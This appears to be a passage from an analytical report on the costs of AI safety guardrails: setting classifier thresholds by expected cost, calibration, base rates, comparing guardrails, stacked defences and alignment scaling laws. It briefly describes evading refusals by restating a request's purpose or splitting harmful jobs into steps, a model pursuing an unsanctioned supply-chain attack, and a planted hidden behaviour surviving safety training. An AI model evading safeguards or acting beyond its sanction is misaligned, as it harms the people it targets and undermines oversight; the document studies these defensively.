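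60c + 40(1 − c) = 55

so c is 0.75, and three-quarters of the blocks concerned cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, the figures come from early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, so they leave out the API.

Fewer fallbacks do not necessarily mean a lower tax, because each fallback can become more expensive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5, as they did with Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Opus 5 scored 29.0%, Fable 5.1 52.6% and Fable 5.2 74.6%. If the test is a fair guide to biology, falling back to Opus 5 cost 23.6 points with Fable 5.1 and 45.6 with Fable 5.2. With 40% fewer biology fallbacks, the total loss becomes

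0.6 × 45.6 / 23.6 = 1.16

times what it was, an increase of 16%. Biologists would still be better off with Fable 5.2, since more of their requests reach a better model, but the gap between what they get and what the model can do would have grown.

This gap is hard to check from the published scores. Fable 5.2 trails Mythos 5.2 by only 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, well within the margin of error that Anthropic gave for the test in September. But for cybersecurity and protein design, the fields where the safeguards intervene most, Anthropic's table gives scores only for Mythos 5.2.

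## Setting thresholds for a particular application

A safety classifier flags requests that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. A developer can change the threshold without retraining anything, and some guardrails, such as *OpenGuardrails* (2025), let each customer set it. The best setting depends on the harm from missing a harmful request, the harm from refusing a harmless one, and the share of requests that are harmful.

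### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let a be the cost of refusing a harmless request and b the cost of answering a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and answering has an expected cost of p × b. Refusing is cheaper when

p × b > (1 − p) × a

which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b)

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless. Similarly, Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Doctors use an equivalent formula to decide whom to treat. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the weights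 in that formula as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients.

Only the ratio of b to a matters, so neither has to be in dollars. But both must be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan warns that people often measure missed opportunities from a different one. For a guardrail, a is the value of the full answer minus the value of whatever the user gets instead, so a useful fallback lowers a. If a weaker model gives harmless users 80% of the value and can't help with the harmful requests, a falls from 1 to 0.2 while b stays at 99, and the threshold drops from 1% to 0.2%.

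### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 1% of the requests it scores at 1% are really harmful.

Guardrails' confidence scores often don't match their accuracy. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 12 datasets and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. WildGuard, the best model at judging requests, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points. On requests designed to get past safeguards, its gap was 34.9 points, even though it still classified most of them correctly. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar problem in a newer guard, Qwen3Guard, which was one of the most accurate in its tests but made comparatively many errors with over 90% confidence.

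In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) used six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. Dividing each model's log-odds by a single fitted number, its "temperature", cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The most overconfident model needed a temperature of 9, which turns a probability of 99.9% into 68%. The correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

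Even corrected probabilities hold only for traffic with the same share of harmful requests as the test set, and half of Hu's items were harmful. Elkan shows how to convert them. In terms of odds,

odds in real traffic = odds on the test set × (odds of harm in real traffic / odds of harm in the test set)

On a balanced test set, a score of 99% means the odds are 99 to 1 that a request is harmful. If only ten in a million real requests are harmful, the same score means a probability of about 0.1%. This conversion assumes that real harmful requests look like those in the test set, but attackers work hard to make theirs look different.

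### A worked example

Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, and can choose between two thresholds. The figures are illustrative, though the false positive rates are similar to the refusal rates Anthropic has published.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (share of harmful requests flagged) | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.38% |
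| Harmful requests stopped per day | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong refusals per day | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 1.9% | 0.26% |

B stops 0.4 more harmful requests a day and wrongly refuses 3,300 more harmless ones. That is 3,300 / 0.4 = 8,250 extra wrong refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. B is therefore worth using only if missing a harmful request is at least 8,250 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one.

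The expected-cost rule gives the same answer. Of the requests that B refuses and A answers, about 0.012% are harmful. If b is 8,250 times a, then a / (a + b) is also 0.012%.

The same calculation applies to having no guardrail and to refusing everything. A wrongly refuses about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Going from B to refusing everything would cost about 10 million wrong refusals per extra harmful request stopped. The cheapest option therefore depends on b / a as follows:

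- Below 53, it is to have no guardrail.
- Between 53 and 8,250, it is setting A.
- Between 8,250 and about 10 million, it is setting B.
- Above about 10 million, it is not to offer the model.

A developer who treats a miss as infinitely bad is in the last group, whatever the quality of the classifier.

The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, can change the answer completely:

| Harmful requests per million | How many times worse a miss must be for B to pay |
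|---|---|
| 1 | 82,500 |
| 10 | 8,250 |
| 100 | 825 |
| 1,000 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 8 |

On a test set where half the requests are harmful, B would be worth using even if missing a harmful request were only a twelfth as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. A threshold chosen on such a set will usually be far too strict for ordinary traffic.

### Fixing one rate and optimising the other

Many developers avoid putting a value on b by fixing the false positive rate and then catching as much harm as they can. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. This let them compare the classifiers' protection at the same refusal rate. On Anthropic's production traffic, however, the rates differed, at 0.073% for the last-generation system and 0.038% for the exchange classifier.

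A developer can also set the threshold to reach a chosen catch rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a "pessimistic" threshold equal to the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. One mislabelled example could lower this threshold enough to cause thousands of wrong refusals, and the method does not guarantee that the classifier will catch attacks that nobody has collected yet.

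The paper's "optimal" threshold maximises the Youden index, which is the catch rate minus the false positive rate. In the worked example, this selects setting B and treats a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, because one percentage point of catch rate is 0.1 requests a day and one point of false positive rate is 10,000. The index looks neutral because it counts a percentage point of each rate equally. Any fixed rate also implies a relative weight for misses and wrong refusals, which developers should work out before they adopt the rate.

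A threshold tuned to a target false positive rate can miss that target on new data. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used three models to detect phishing and spam, with thresholds tuned to a 1% false positive rate on one set of emails. On new emails, the rate was 0.8% for a fine-tuned BERT, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude gave only 11 different scores across all the emails, so its threshold could move only in large steps.

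Their remedy, conformal calibration, compares each new email with n emails known to be legitimate:

rank = (1 + number of legitimate emails with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

The system flags an email if its rank is at most the target rate. With 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% target, it flags a new email only if at most 19 of those 2,000 scored at least as high. The expected false positive rate is then at most 1%, provided new legitimate emails resemble the old ones.

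The guarantee covers only false positives, and meeting it can lower the catch rate. Claude's false positive rate fell to 0.8%, and its catch rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's catch rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use. Lower false positive targets also need more data. For a target of 0.05%, the method needs at least 1,999 harmless examples before it can flag anything.

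### Comparing guardrails when b is uncertain

People who disagree about b may still agree on which guardrail is better. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical tests, provides a way to check. It calculates a test's net benefit:

net benefit = catch rate × share harmful − false positive rate × share harmless × w

Here w is a / b, the value of avoiding one wrong refusal measured in harmful requests stopped.

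Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer accepts nine unnecessary ones, so w is 1/9. In their example, 10% of patients have such a cancer, and a test catches 40% of those cases with a false positive rate of 10%. Its net benefit is

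0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.03

This is worth as much as finding three cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. With the same w, biopsying everyone and biopsying no one both have a net benefit of zero.

For the worked example, net benefit in harmful requests stopped per day is:

| How many times worse a miss is | No guardrail | Setting A | Setting B | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
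| 50 | 0 | −0.5 | −66.1 | −19,990 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9.0 | 6.1 | −990 |
| 8,250 | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | −111 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0 |

If a team can agree only that a miss is between 100 and 5,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, it can choose A without narrowing the range further.

Including the option of no guardrail can change which choice is best. Hu compares moderators by expected cost and finds that OLMo-2-7B is the best choice when at most 5% of content is harmful, although it misses 54% of harmful items and flags 10% of harmless ones. If 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, OLMo's expected cost is 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for having no moderator. On Hu's average error rates, OLMo never has the lowest expected cost, because whenever harm is rare or mild enough for it to beat the more accurate Qwen2.5-32B, having no moderator is better still, though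 sometimes by a narrow margin.

### Which cost binds first

The expected-cost rule weighs misses against wrong refusals, but guardrails also take time and money. In most applications, one cost becomes unacceptable before the others, and a limit on that cost rules out some mechanisms before anyone chooses a threshold. The limits in the last column are invented illustrations:

| Application | Cost that binds first | Kind of limit | Example |
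|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | Delay | Ceiling on the slowest replies | 99% of replies start at most 0.2 seconds later |
| Overnight document processing | Computing and staff time | Budget per batch, with a deadline | $50 and 200 staff reviews per 100,000 documents, finished by 6 a.m. |
| Hospital tool | Clinical answers refused or weakened | Separate ceiling for each kind of question | At most 1 in 2,000 medication questions |
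| Agent that can run code | Irreversible harm | Ban on certain actions without approval, then a ceiling on failed jobs | No deletions without approval; at most 2% of jobs wrongly stopped |

#### Voice assistant

Users of a voice assistant notice silence, so the limit on delay should apply to a high percentile, not the average. Such a limit probably excludes guardrails that write out their reasoning. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that one such guard took about 150 times as long as a smaller guard that gives its verdict in a single pass. The faster guard was slightly better overall at recognising harmful answers, but worse at recognising harmful requests. It can also check an answer one sentence at a time. The assistant could therefore check the second sentence while speaking the first, so users would wait only for the first check.

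*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) limits its guardrail to a delay of 150 milliseconds and a false positive rate of 3%. The guardrail's 95th percentile delay was 118 milliseconds, and the chosen threshold gave a false positive rate of 2.7% and missed 2.0% of unsafe inputs.

#### Overnight document processing

A few extra hours don't matter if the batch is ready by morning, so the company can use slower checks and large batches. A flagged document can wait for a person to review it, so a false positive takes only a few minutes of staff time. The number of documents staff can review determines the flag rate. If they can review 200 out of every 100,000, the rate is 0.2%.

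Human review helps only if the classifier tends to be less confident on the items it gets wrong. Hu calculated the effect of sending a reviewer the half of the items on which each model was least confident. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate on the remaining items fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo still got 24.7% of its remaining items wrong. Bista and colleagues set a separate threshold for each response to a suspicious email: review by an analyst, review by a specialist, or automatic blocking that staff can reverse. This fits the expected-cost rule, because each response has a different value of *a*.

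#### Hospital tool

A wrong refusal can delay treatment, so *a* is high, and it is much higher for a question about an overdose than for one about the wording of a leaflet. If only staff can log in, harmful requests should also be rarer than on a public chatbot. Both are reasons for a higher threshold.

General-purpose classifiers can misjudge professional language. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a classifier with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions that contained alarming words. A hospital can't assume the same result for medical questions, so it needs to test the classifier on its own staff's questions.

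Clinicians can also help set a plausible range for b / a. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* considers thresholds from 5% to 20% for a model that predicts bleeding after tonsil surgery. These thresholds are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% but below the risk at which not acting would be unreasonable. Staff could answer a similar question about refusals, such as how many wrongly refused medication questions they would accept to stop one dangerous answer.

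#### Agent that can run code

An agent can delete data or attack other systems, so its developer should limit what it can do before tuning a classifier. Checking requests one at a time is weak protection. In Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, three leading models refused one cybersecurity prompt but complied with another that asked for identical actions, because the stated purpose was different. Attackers can also split a harmful job into steps that each look harmless. Sometimes the danger comes from the agent's own choices. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on.

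Long jobs also need a very low false positive rate. If errors are independent, a guardrail that checks 200 actions in a job interrupts 87% of harmless jobs when its false positive rate is 1% per action, and about 10% when the rate is 0.05%.

#### Borrowed rules of thumb

A rule such as "under 1% false positives" is therefore useless unless it is set for a particular application. A 1% rate means ten staff reviews in a batch of 1,000 documents, which is trivial, but 10,000 wrong refusals a day on a service with a million daily requests. For the agent with 200 checks, it would spoil most jobs.

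### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

The main objection to this method is that nobody knows b or the base rate for the worst harms. A developer might think that helping someone build a biological weapon is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and that between one and 100 requests per million ask for such help. In the worked example, B would then be the better setting if a miss were at least 825 times as bad as a wrong refusal at the highest base rate, or at least 82,500 times as bad at the lowest, so the developer's estimates support either setting.

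Attackers adapt, so a catch rate measured on old attacks may not last. Even a stable rate offers less protection when attackers can retry. If attempts are independent, an attacker facing a 95% catch rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 14 tries, and one facing a 99% rate in about 69. Suspending accounts after repeated flags may therefore protect better than a stricter threshold, with less disruption to ordinary users.

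The objection is right that the rule can't produce a trustworthy threshold for such harms by itself. Developers can deal with this in three ways, each with its own drawbacks.

#### Safety margins

A developer can set the threshold lower than its best estimates imply, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's broad biology classifier. If b might be ten times the estimate, the threshold should fall to about a tenth of its value. Choosing B over A as a precaution adds 3,300 wrong refusals a day. The developer should publish that figure and revisit the decision when the classifier improves.

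#### Hard limits on risk

The developer can instead set a maximum acceptable risk and compare costs only among the systems that stay below it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, explain how. The risk is

expected annual harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Testers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer adds that to the time an attacker would need with an unprotected model. Suppose a project takes 60 days with the unprotected model and the safeguards add 50. If 30% of would-be attackers would persist for 60 days and 10% for 110, the safeguards prevent two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The developer then subtracts the harm that would have happened if the model did not exist.

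If the result is above the limit, the developer doesn't release the model. After release, testers keep looking for weaknesses. If the forecast risk exceeds the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

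Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that overly cautious estimates could burden companies unnecessarily. Using a limit still requires a hard judgement, but about the limit instead of b. This is an improvement because a company or regulator can set the limit publicly before anyone knows which products it will affect. In the worked example, if A stays below the limit, the limit gives no reason to accept B's extra refusals. If neither setting stays below it, the developer needs a better classifier or fewer users.

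Official guidance supports this order of work but doesn't supply the numbers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents Clymer and colleagues' method as one way to connect test results to a given level of risk. Both concentrate on protection and set no acceptable rate of wrong refusals. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, gives wrong refusals more attention. It says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report false positive rates on harmless prompts and assess each major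 deployment separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

#### Different thresholds for verified users

A developer can also reduce uncertainty about the base rate by finding out who its users are. If harmful requests are 100 times rarer among verified biologists than in general traffic, B is worth using for that group only if a miss is at least 825,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Biologists also lose more from each refusal than other users do. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

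Verification can also raise the share of harmful requests in the remaining traffic. Suppose 10 of 10,000 biology requests are harmful, and the users who made 8,000 of the harmless requests get verified and move to the separate programme. The harmful share of the rest rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which justifies a stricter threshold for unverified users. Students and independent researchers who can't get verified would be worse off. Verified accounts can also be stolen or misused, and GovAI recommends extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes a model's restrictions.

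## Comparing safety mechanisms and reporting their costs

A developer that has measured the costs of several safety mechanisms can choose between them most easily in stages. It compares the mechanisms at the same level of safety, discards any that another option beats on every measure, and only then decides how much each remaining cost matters.

### Matching the level of safety

A mechanism can appear to have a low alignment tax because it does very little. Suppose guardrail A catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, while B catches 96% and wrongly flags 1.5%. If the developer raises B's threshold until B also catches 90%, its false positive rate might fall to 0.6%. B would then be the better guardrail at that level of safety, even though it wrongly flagged more harmless requests than A at its original threshold.

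Safety training has no threshold to adjust, but a developer can train several versions of different strengths and compare those that reach the same safety score. When a mechanism has only one setting, the developer can set a minimum level of safety, drop every option below it, and weigh any extra safety as a benefit at the end. The developer needs to test all the options on the same harmful requests and with the same model, because a guardrail has less to prevent when the model already refuses most attacks.

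### Discarding options that lose on every count

An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. People who disagree about what matters can still agree to discard it. The list of options should include having no mechanism, which dominates any mechanism that prevents no harm and makes some other measure worse.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six small open models. One of them, a perplexity filter, comes close to losing in this way. It blocks prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the share of unsafe prompts accepted from 7.5% to 7.0%, but raised outright refusals of ordinary harmless requests from 1.6% to 42.9%. Almost any developer would be better off without it. Yet the paper recommends simple rule-based checks like this one as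 often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because the filter barely changed benchmark scores and added few tokens. A comparison that counted only those two costs would rank the filter among the best options, despite all the harmless requests it refuses.

### Thirteen guardrails on five measures

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison, which they call a Security-Efficiency-Utility evaluation. They tested 13 versions of nine guardrails, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five measures. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer from the whole system. Pass rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, whether or not the model then refuses. The other three are average extra delay, extra peak memory and the false positive rate.

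The ranking averages five measures, each rescaled so that the best guardrail scored 1 and the worst 0. The last three measures come from 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. The table shows nine of the 13 versions, with the two security measures as percentages and the rest as scores. "Pre" versions check the request and "Post" versions check the answer.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Pass rate | Delay score | Memory score | False positive score | Combined score |
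|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard (Post) | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | 15.0% | 36.1% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard (Post) | 15.8% | 15.8% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WildGuard (Pre) | 14.3% | 35.2% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 64.0% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
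| GuardReasoner (Post) | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GuardReasoner (Pre) | 13.5% | 28.0% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks succeeded. The two safest options were versions of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. They were also the slowest and used the most memory, and the safer one came last in the ranking.

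Other safe guardrails made more mistakes on harmless prompts. WildGuard (Pre), the third safest, wrongly flagged over 10% of the OR-Bench prompts. When it checked answers instead, it flagged under 5%, but it had to wait for the model to finish, and slightly more attacks succeeded. GradientCuff, the fourth safest, wrongly flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions, more than any other guardrail. The trade-off isn't universal, since SelfDefend (Intent) was nearly as safe as these and added almost no delay.

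PromptGuard beats GradSafe on all five measures, so GradSafe can be ruled out. GradSafe is the only one of the 13 guardrails that another beats on every measure, partly because a poor option can more easily stay in a comparison with many measures by doing well on one of them. SmoothLLM, for example, stays in only because its pass rate is better than PromptGuard's. Pass rate partly repeats attack success, and PromptGuard beats SmoothLLM on the other four measures. SmoothLLM also let more attacks succeed than using no guardrail did.

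### What a combined score hides

The combined score ranks PromptGuard first among the twelve remaining options, but that ranking depends on weights that were not chosen for a particular application. The score weights five measures equally. Two concern security, two concern computing resources and one concerns false positives, so these categories get 40%, 40% and 20% of the weight. If attack success gets 60% and the other four measures get 10% each, SelfDefend (Intent) leads PromptGuard by 0.85 to 0.83.

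Rescaling adds a second, less visible set of weights. The scale for attack success runs from 13.5% to 30.3%, a range of 16.8 percentage points. The scale for false positives covers at most 22.1 points, because the worst guardrail flagged 22.1% of the harmless prompts. One point of attack success therefore counts up to 1.3 times as much as one point of false positives. If ten in a million requests are attacks, the ranking gives a successful attack up to about 130,000 times the weight of a wrong refusal, even before counting the pass rate.

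The scale also depends on which guardrails are compared. Removing SmoothLLM lowers the worst attack success rate to 23.9%, which changes every guardrail's security score. Llama Guard (Post) then falls from second place to fourth, even though its own test results are the same.

Averages within each measure also hide differences. PromptGuard, the top-ranked guardrail, completely stopped three of the nine kinds of attack and made no real difference to the other six. A developer who mainly faces those six would get almost no protection from it.

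A safety mechanism can also reduce performance much more in some subjects than in others. When Zhang and colleagues added Llama Guard to Llama-3.1-8B, the model's mathematics score on MMLU-Pro stayed at 48%, but its health score fell from 53% to 15%. Part of that fall may come from how they scored the answers, since they also found that this setup refused only 2.8% of ordinary requests outright.

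A team at IBM kept its measures separate. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, assessed how well different techniques detect harm, how good the corrected answers are, how much time and memory they need, and how well they hold up under attack. The techniques included three "aligners", models that rewrite another model's answers to remove harm:

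| Aligner | Size (parameters) | Rewrite preferred to original | Time per 16 prompts | Peak memory | Harmfulness under attack (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-aligner | 2 billion | 99–100% | 11–14 s | 13 GB | 0.19 |
| w2s-aligner | 7 billion | 89–95% | 19–22 s | 38–39 GB | 0.06 |
| Ethical-aligner | 7 billion | 33–63% | 20–23 s | 32–33 GB | 0.05 |

The last column shows the mean score across three base models, which was 0.25 without an aligner. The paper gives a mean of 0.121 for one of these models, but the figures in that row average 0.164, so I used 0.164 to calculate the 0.25. Granite-aligner was best on quality, speed and memory but by far the weakest under attack, so none of the three aligners is best on every measure.

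Granite-aligner's speed and high preference rate both need qualifying. Its speed comes largely from its smaller size, as the paper acknowledges. It rewrites only the answers it flags as harmful, and an unchanged answer can't be preferred to the original. A preference rate near 100% therefore suggests that the comparison left out unchanged answers, which would give Granite-aligner an easier sample. Azmat and colleagues would like a single index but have not found a sound one, because equal scores on two rescaled measures may not represent equal performance.

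### Why the costs of stacked mechanisms do not add up

Developers often use several mechanisms at once, and the cost of the whole stack is rarely the sum of the separate costs. For two filters,

combined false positive rate = rate of A + rate of B − share that both flag

If two filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, their combined rate is 1% when they flag the same requests, 1.99% when their errors are independent, and 2% when they flag entirely different requests. Filters trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, which would bring the combined rate closer to 1%. To measure it, a developer has to run both filters on the same requests and record both results.

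Overlap also makes it hard to say how many false positives each filter adds. If each filter flags 1% of harmless requests, and both flag the same 0.6%, the combined rate is 1.4%, but removing either filter lowers it by only 0.4 points. When deciding whether to keep the second filter, the developer should compare those 0.4 points with the harm that only the second filter catches.

Protection overlaps in the same way. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 23.7% of attacks succeeded against the unguarded model, and the guardrail GuardReasoner (Pre) let 28.0% of all attacks through. If those failures were independent, 6.6% of attacks (0.237 × 0.280) would succeed against the two together. The actual figure was 13.5%, mainly because one kind of attack succeeded against the model 91% of the time and got past the guardrail 96% of the time.

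When checks run one after another, their delays to a request add up, but when they run in parallel, the request waits only for the slower one. Percentiles of delay don't add up in either case. Suppose each of two checks delays 0.8% of requests by two seconds and the rest not at all. The 99th percentile of extra delay is zero for each check alone. If they delay different requests, 1.6% of requests are slow, and the 99th percentile for the two checks together is two seconds.

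Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, examined a real stack, their own system CASCADE. It screens text that reaches a language model through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. CASCADE uses rules and a comparison with known examples to sort each text into "allow", "review by a person" or "block", and a small language model can then recheck doubtful cases.

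That second look took 2.5 seconds for each of the 32.6% of texts that got one, or about 0.8 seconds averaged over all 5,000. It turned 1,492 reviews into blocks but flagged no new texts, so its benefit is the staff time it saves, provided the blocks are correct.

The same paper describes a stack by Jamshidi and others, who tested three models with individual false positive rates of 3%, 5% and 10%. The full stack raised the false positive rate to 21.6%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 93.5% to 78.4%.

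Safety training that targets one fault can also reduce another. In a pilot study, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) trained models of several sizes to correct one fault at a time. Training them to avoid false answers also reduced risky answers to questions about matters such as seeking power, by 16 percentage points on average. Training on those questions reduced false answers by 14 points. The cost of correcting both faults may therefore be less than the sum of their separate costs.

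### Whether today's cost predicts tomorrow's

Canale's main question was how the cost of such corrections changes as models grow. The study defines the alignment burden as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. The resource can be training data, computation or lost capability. If it is lost capability, the burden is the performance tax at a matched level of safety. For each risk, the proposed law is

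B = a × N^α

where B is the burden, N is the model's size or capability, and a and α are constants to measure. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share that this risk takes up changes as N^(α − 1). An α of 0 describes a problem solved once, and an α of 1 an ongoing problem whose share stays constant. With an α of 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times the safety work, so the share falls to 40% of what it was. With an α above 1, the share keeps growing.

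Canale preregistered two studies, recording the analysis plan before the results were known. The first reanalysed public data on text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computation needed to reduce attack success to 10% on the main task grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). This computation fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

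The second study was the pilot, which fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters:

| Fault to correct | α for computation | 95% interval | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | Share falls |
| Risky answers about power, survival and similar goals | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | Share falls |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | Undetermined |
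| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger unknown to the trainer | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

The third row includes two training runs that Canale added after the registered ones. The registered runs alone had given 0.89. In the last row, the hidden behaviour survived the safety training at four of the five sizes tested.

These exponents are a poor basis for forecasting the burden in larger models. For the risky answers, α rose from 0.48 to 0.71 when Canale left out models below 3 billion parameters. Near 72 billion parameters, the estimates for the first two faults were both close to 1, with wide intervals, so the falling share may already have levelled off. This would be expected if the total burden is a sum of several power laws, because the fastest-growing one eventually dominates and a fit to small models underestimates the growth.

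The result for false answers also depends on the target, a fixed error rate of 10%. Larger models started closer to it, so they had less to correct. When the target was to halve each model's own error rate, α rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. A repeat on the Qwen3 family gave the same verdicts for the first two faults, but the verdict for risky answers depended on the smallest model. The burden also excludes the work of finding the faults. Canale makes no claim about leading models.

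Better methods can change a cost faster than growth in model size does. The slow reasoning guardrail ARBITER and its much faster successor LR-Guard both date from 2026. Islam and colleagues trained a version of each on three datasets and compared them by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a guardrail catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the matching tests, LR-Guard scored 88.0, 88.9 and 83.7, and ARBITER scored 87.2, 89.1 and 82.3. Because LR-Guard was about as accurate as ARBITER, a developer who rejected reasoning guardrails over ARBITER's delay would have had reason to reconsider within months. The computing cost of Anthropic's classifiers also fell steeply within a year.

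### Mistaking general progress for safety

Comparing mechanisms at matched safety depends on a good measure of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks allow general improvements in capability to be presented as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. They then combined each model's scores into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

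Two common alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with general capability at 78.7% and 62.1%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench tracked general capability more closely than a typical capability test tracked another. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks and recommend that new benchmarks report their correlation with capability.

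The alignment tax can look too low when gains from a model's general capability are credited to its safety work. Suppose a company's new model scores 10 points higher on a safety benchmark and also does better at mathematics. The safety work seems to have had a negative tax. If models of that capability usually score 8 points higher anyway, the safety work accounts for only about 2 of the 10 points. Comparing the same model with and without the mechanism largely avoids this mistake.

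An improvement can still be worthwhile when the correlation is high, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. A benchmark with a low correlation may still be a poor measure of safety. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also measure which answers people like, so their results provide little evidence about tests of harmful requests.

### How often papers report costs

Two small reviews suggest that incomplete reporting is common. Zhang and colleagues list ten earlier works, four that propose defences and six benchmarks. By their account, none measured all three of over-refusal, lost performance and computing cost. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined six defences for the Model Context Protocol. Three of the six papers gave a usable false positive rate for the defence, two gave none, and one gave rates only for its tool for testing attacks.

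Neither review covers a representative sample of papers, and Zhang and colleagues had an interest in finding a gap that their own study could fill. Their list omits a study by Wang and colleagues that measured security, delay, memory and false positives a year earlier. *SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a defence, also reports extra delay, token use and accuracy on ordinary tasks alongside its safety results.

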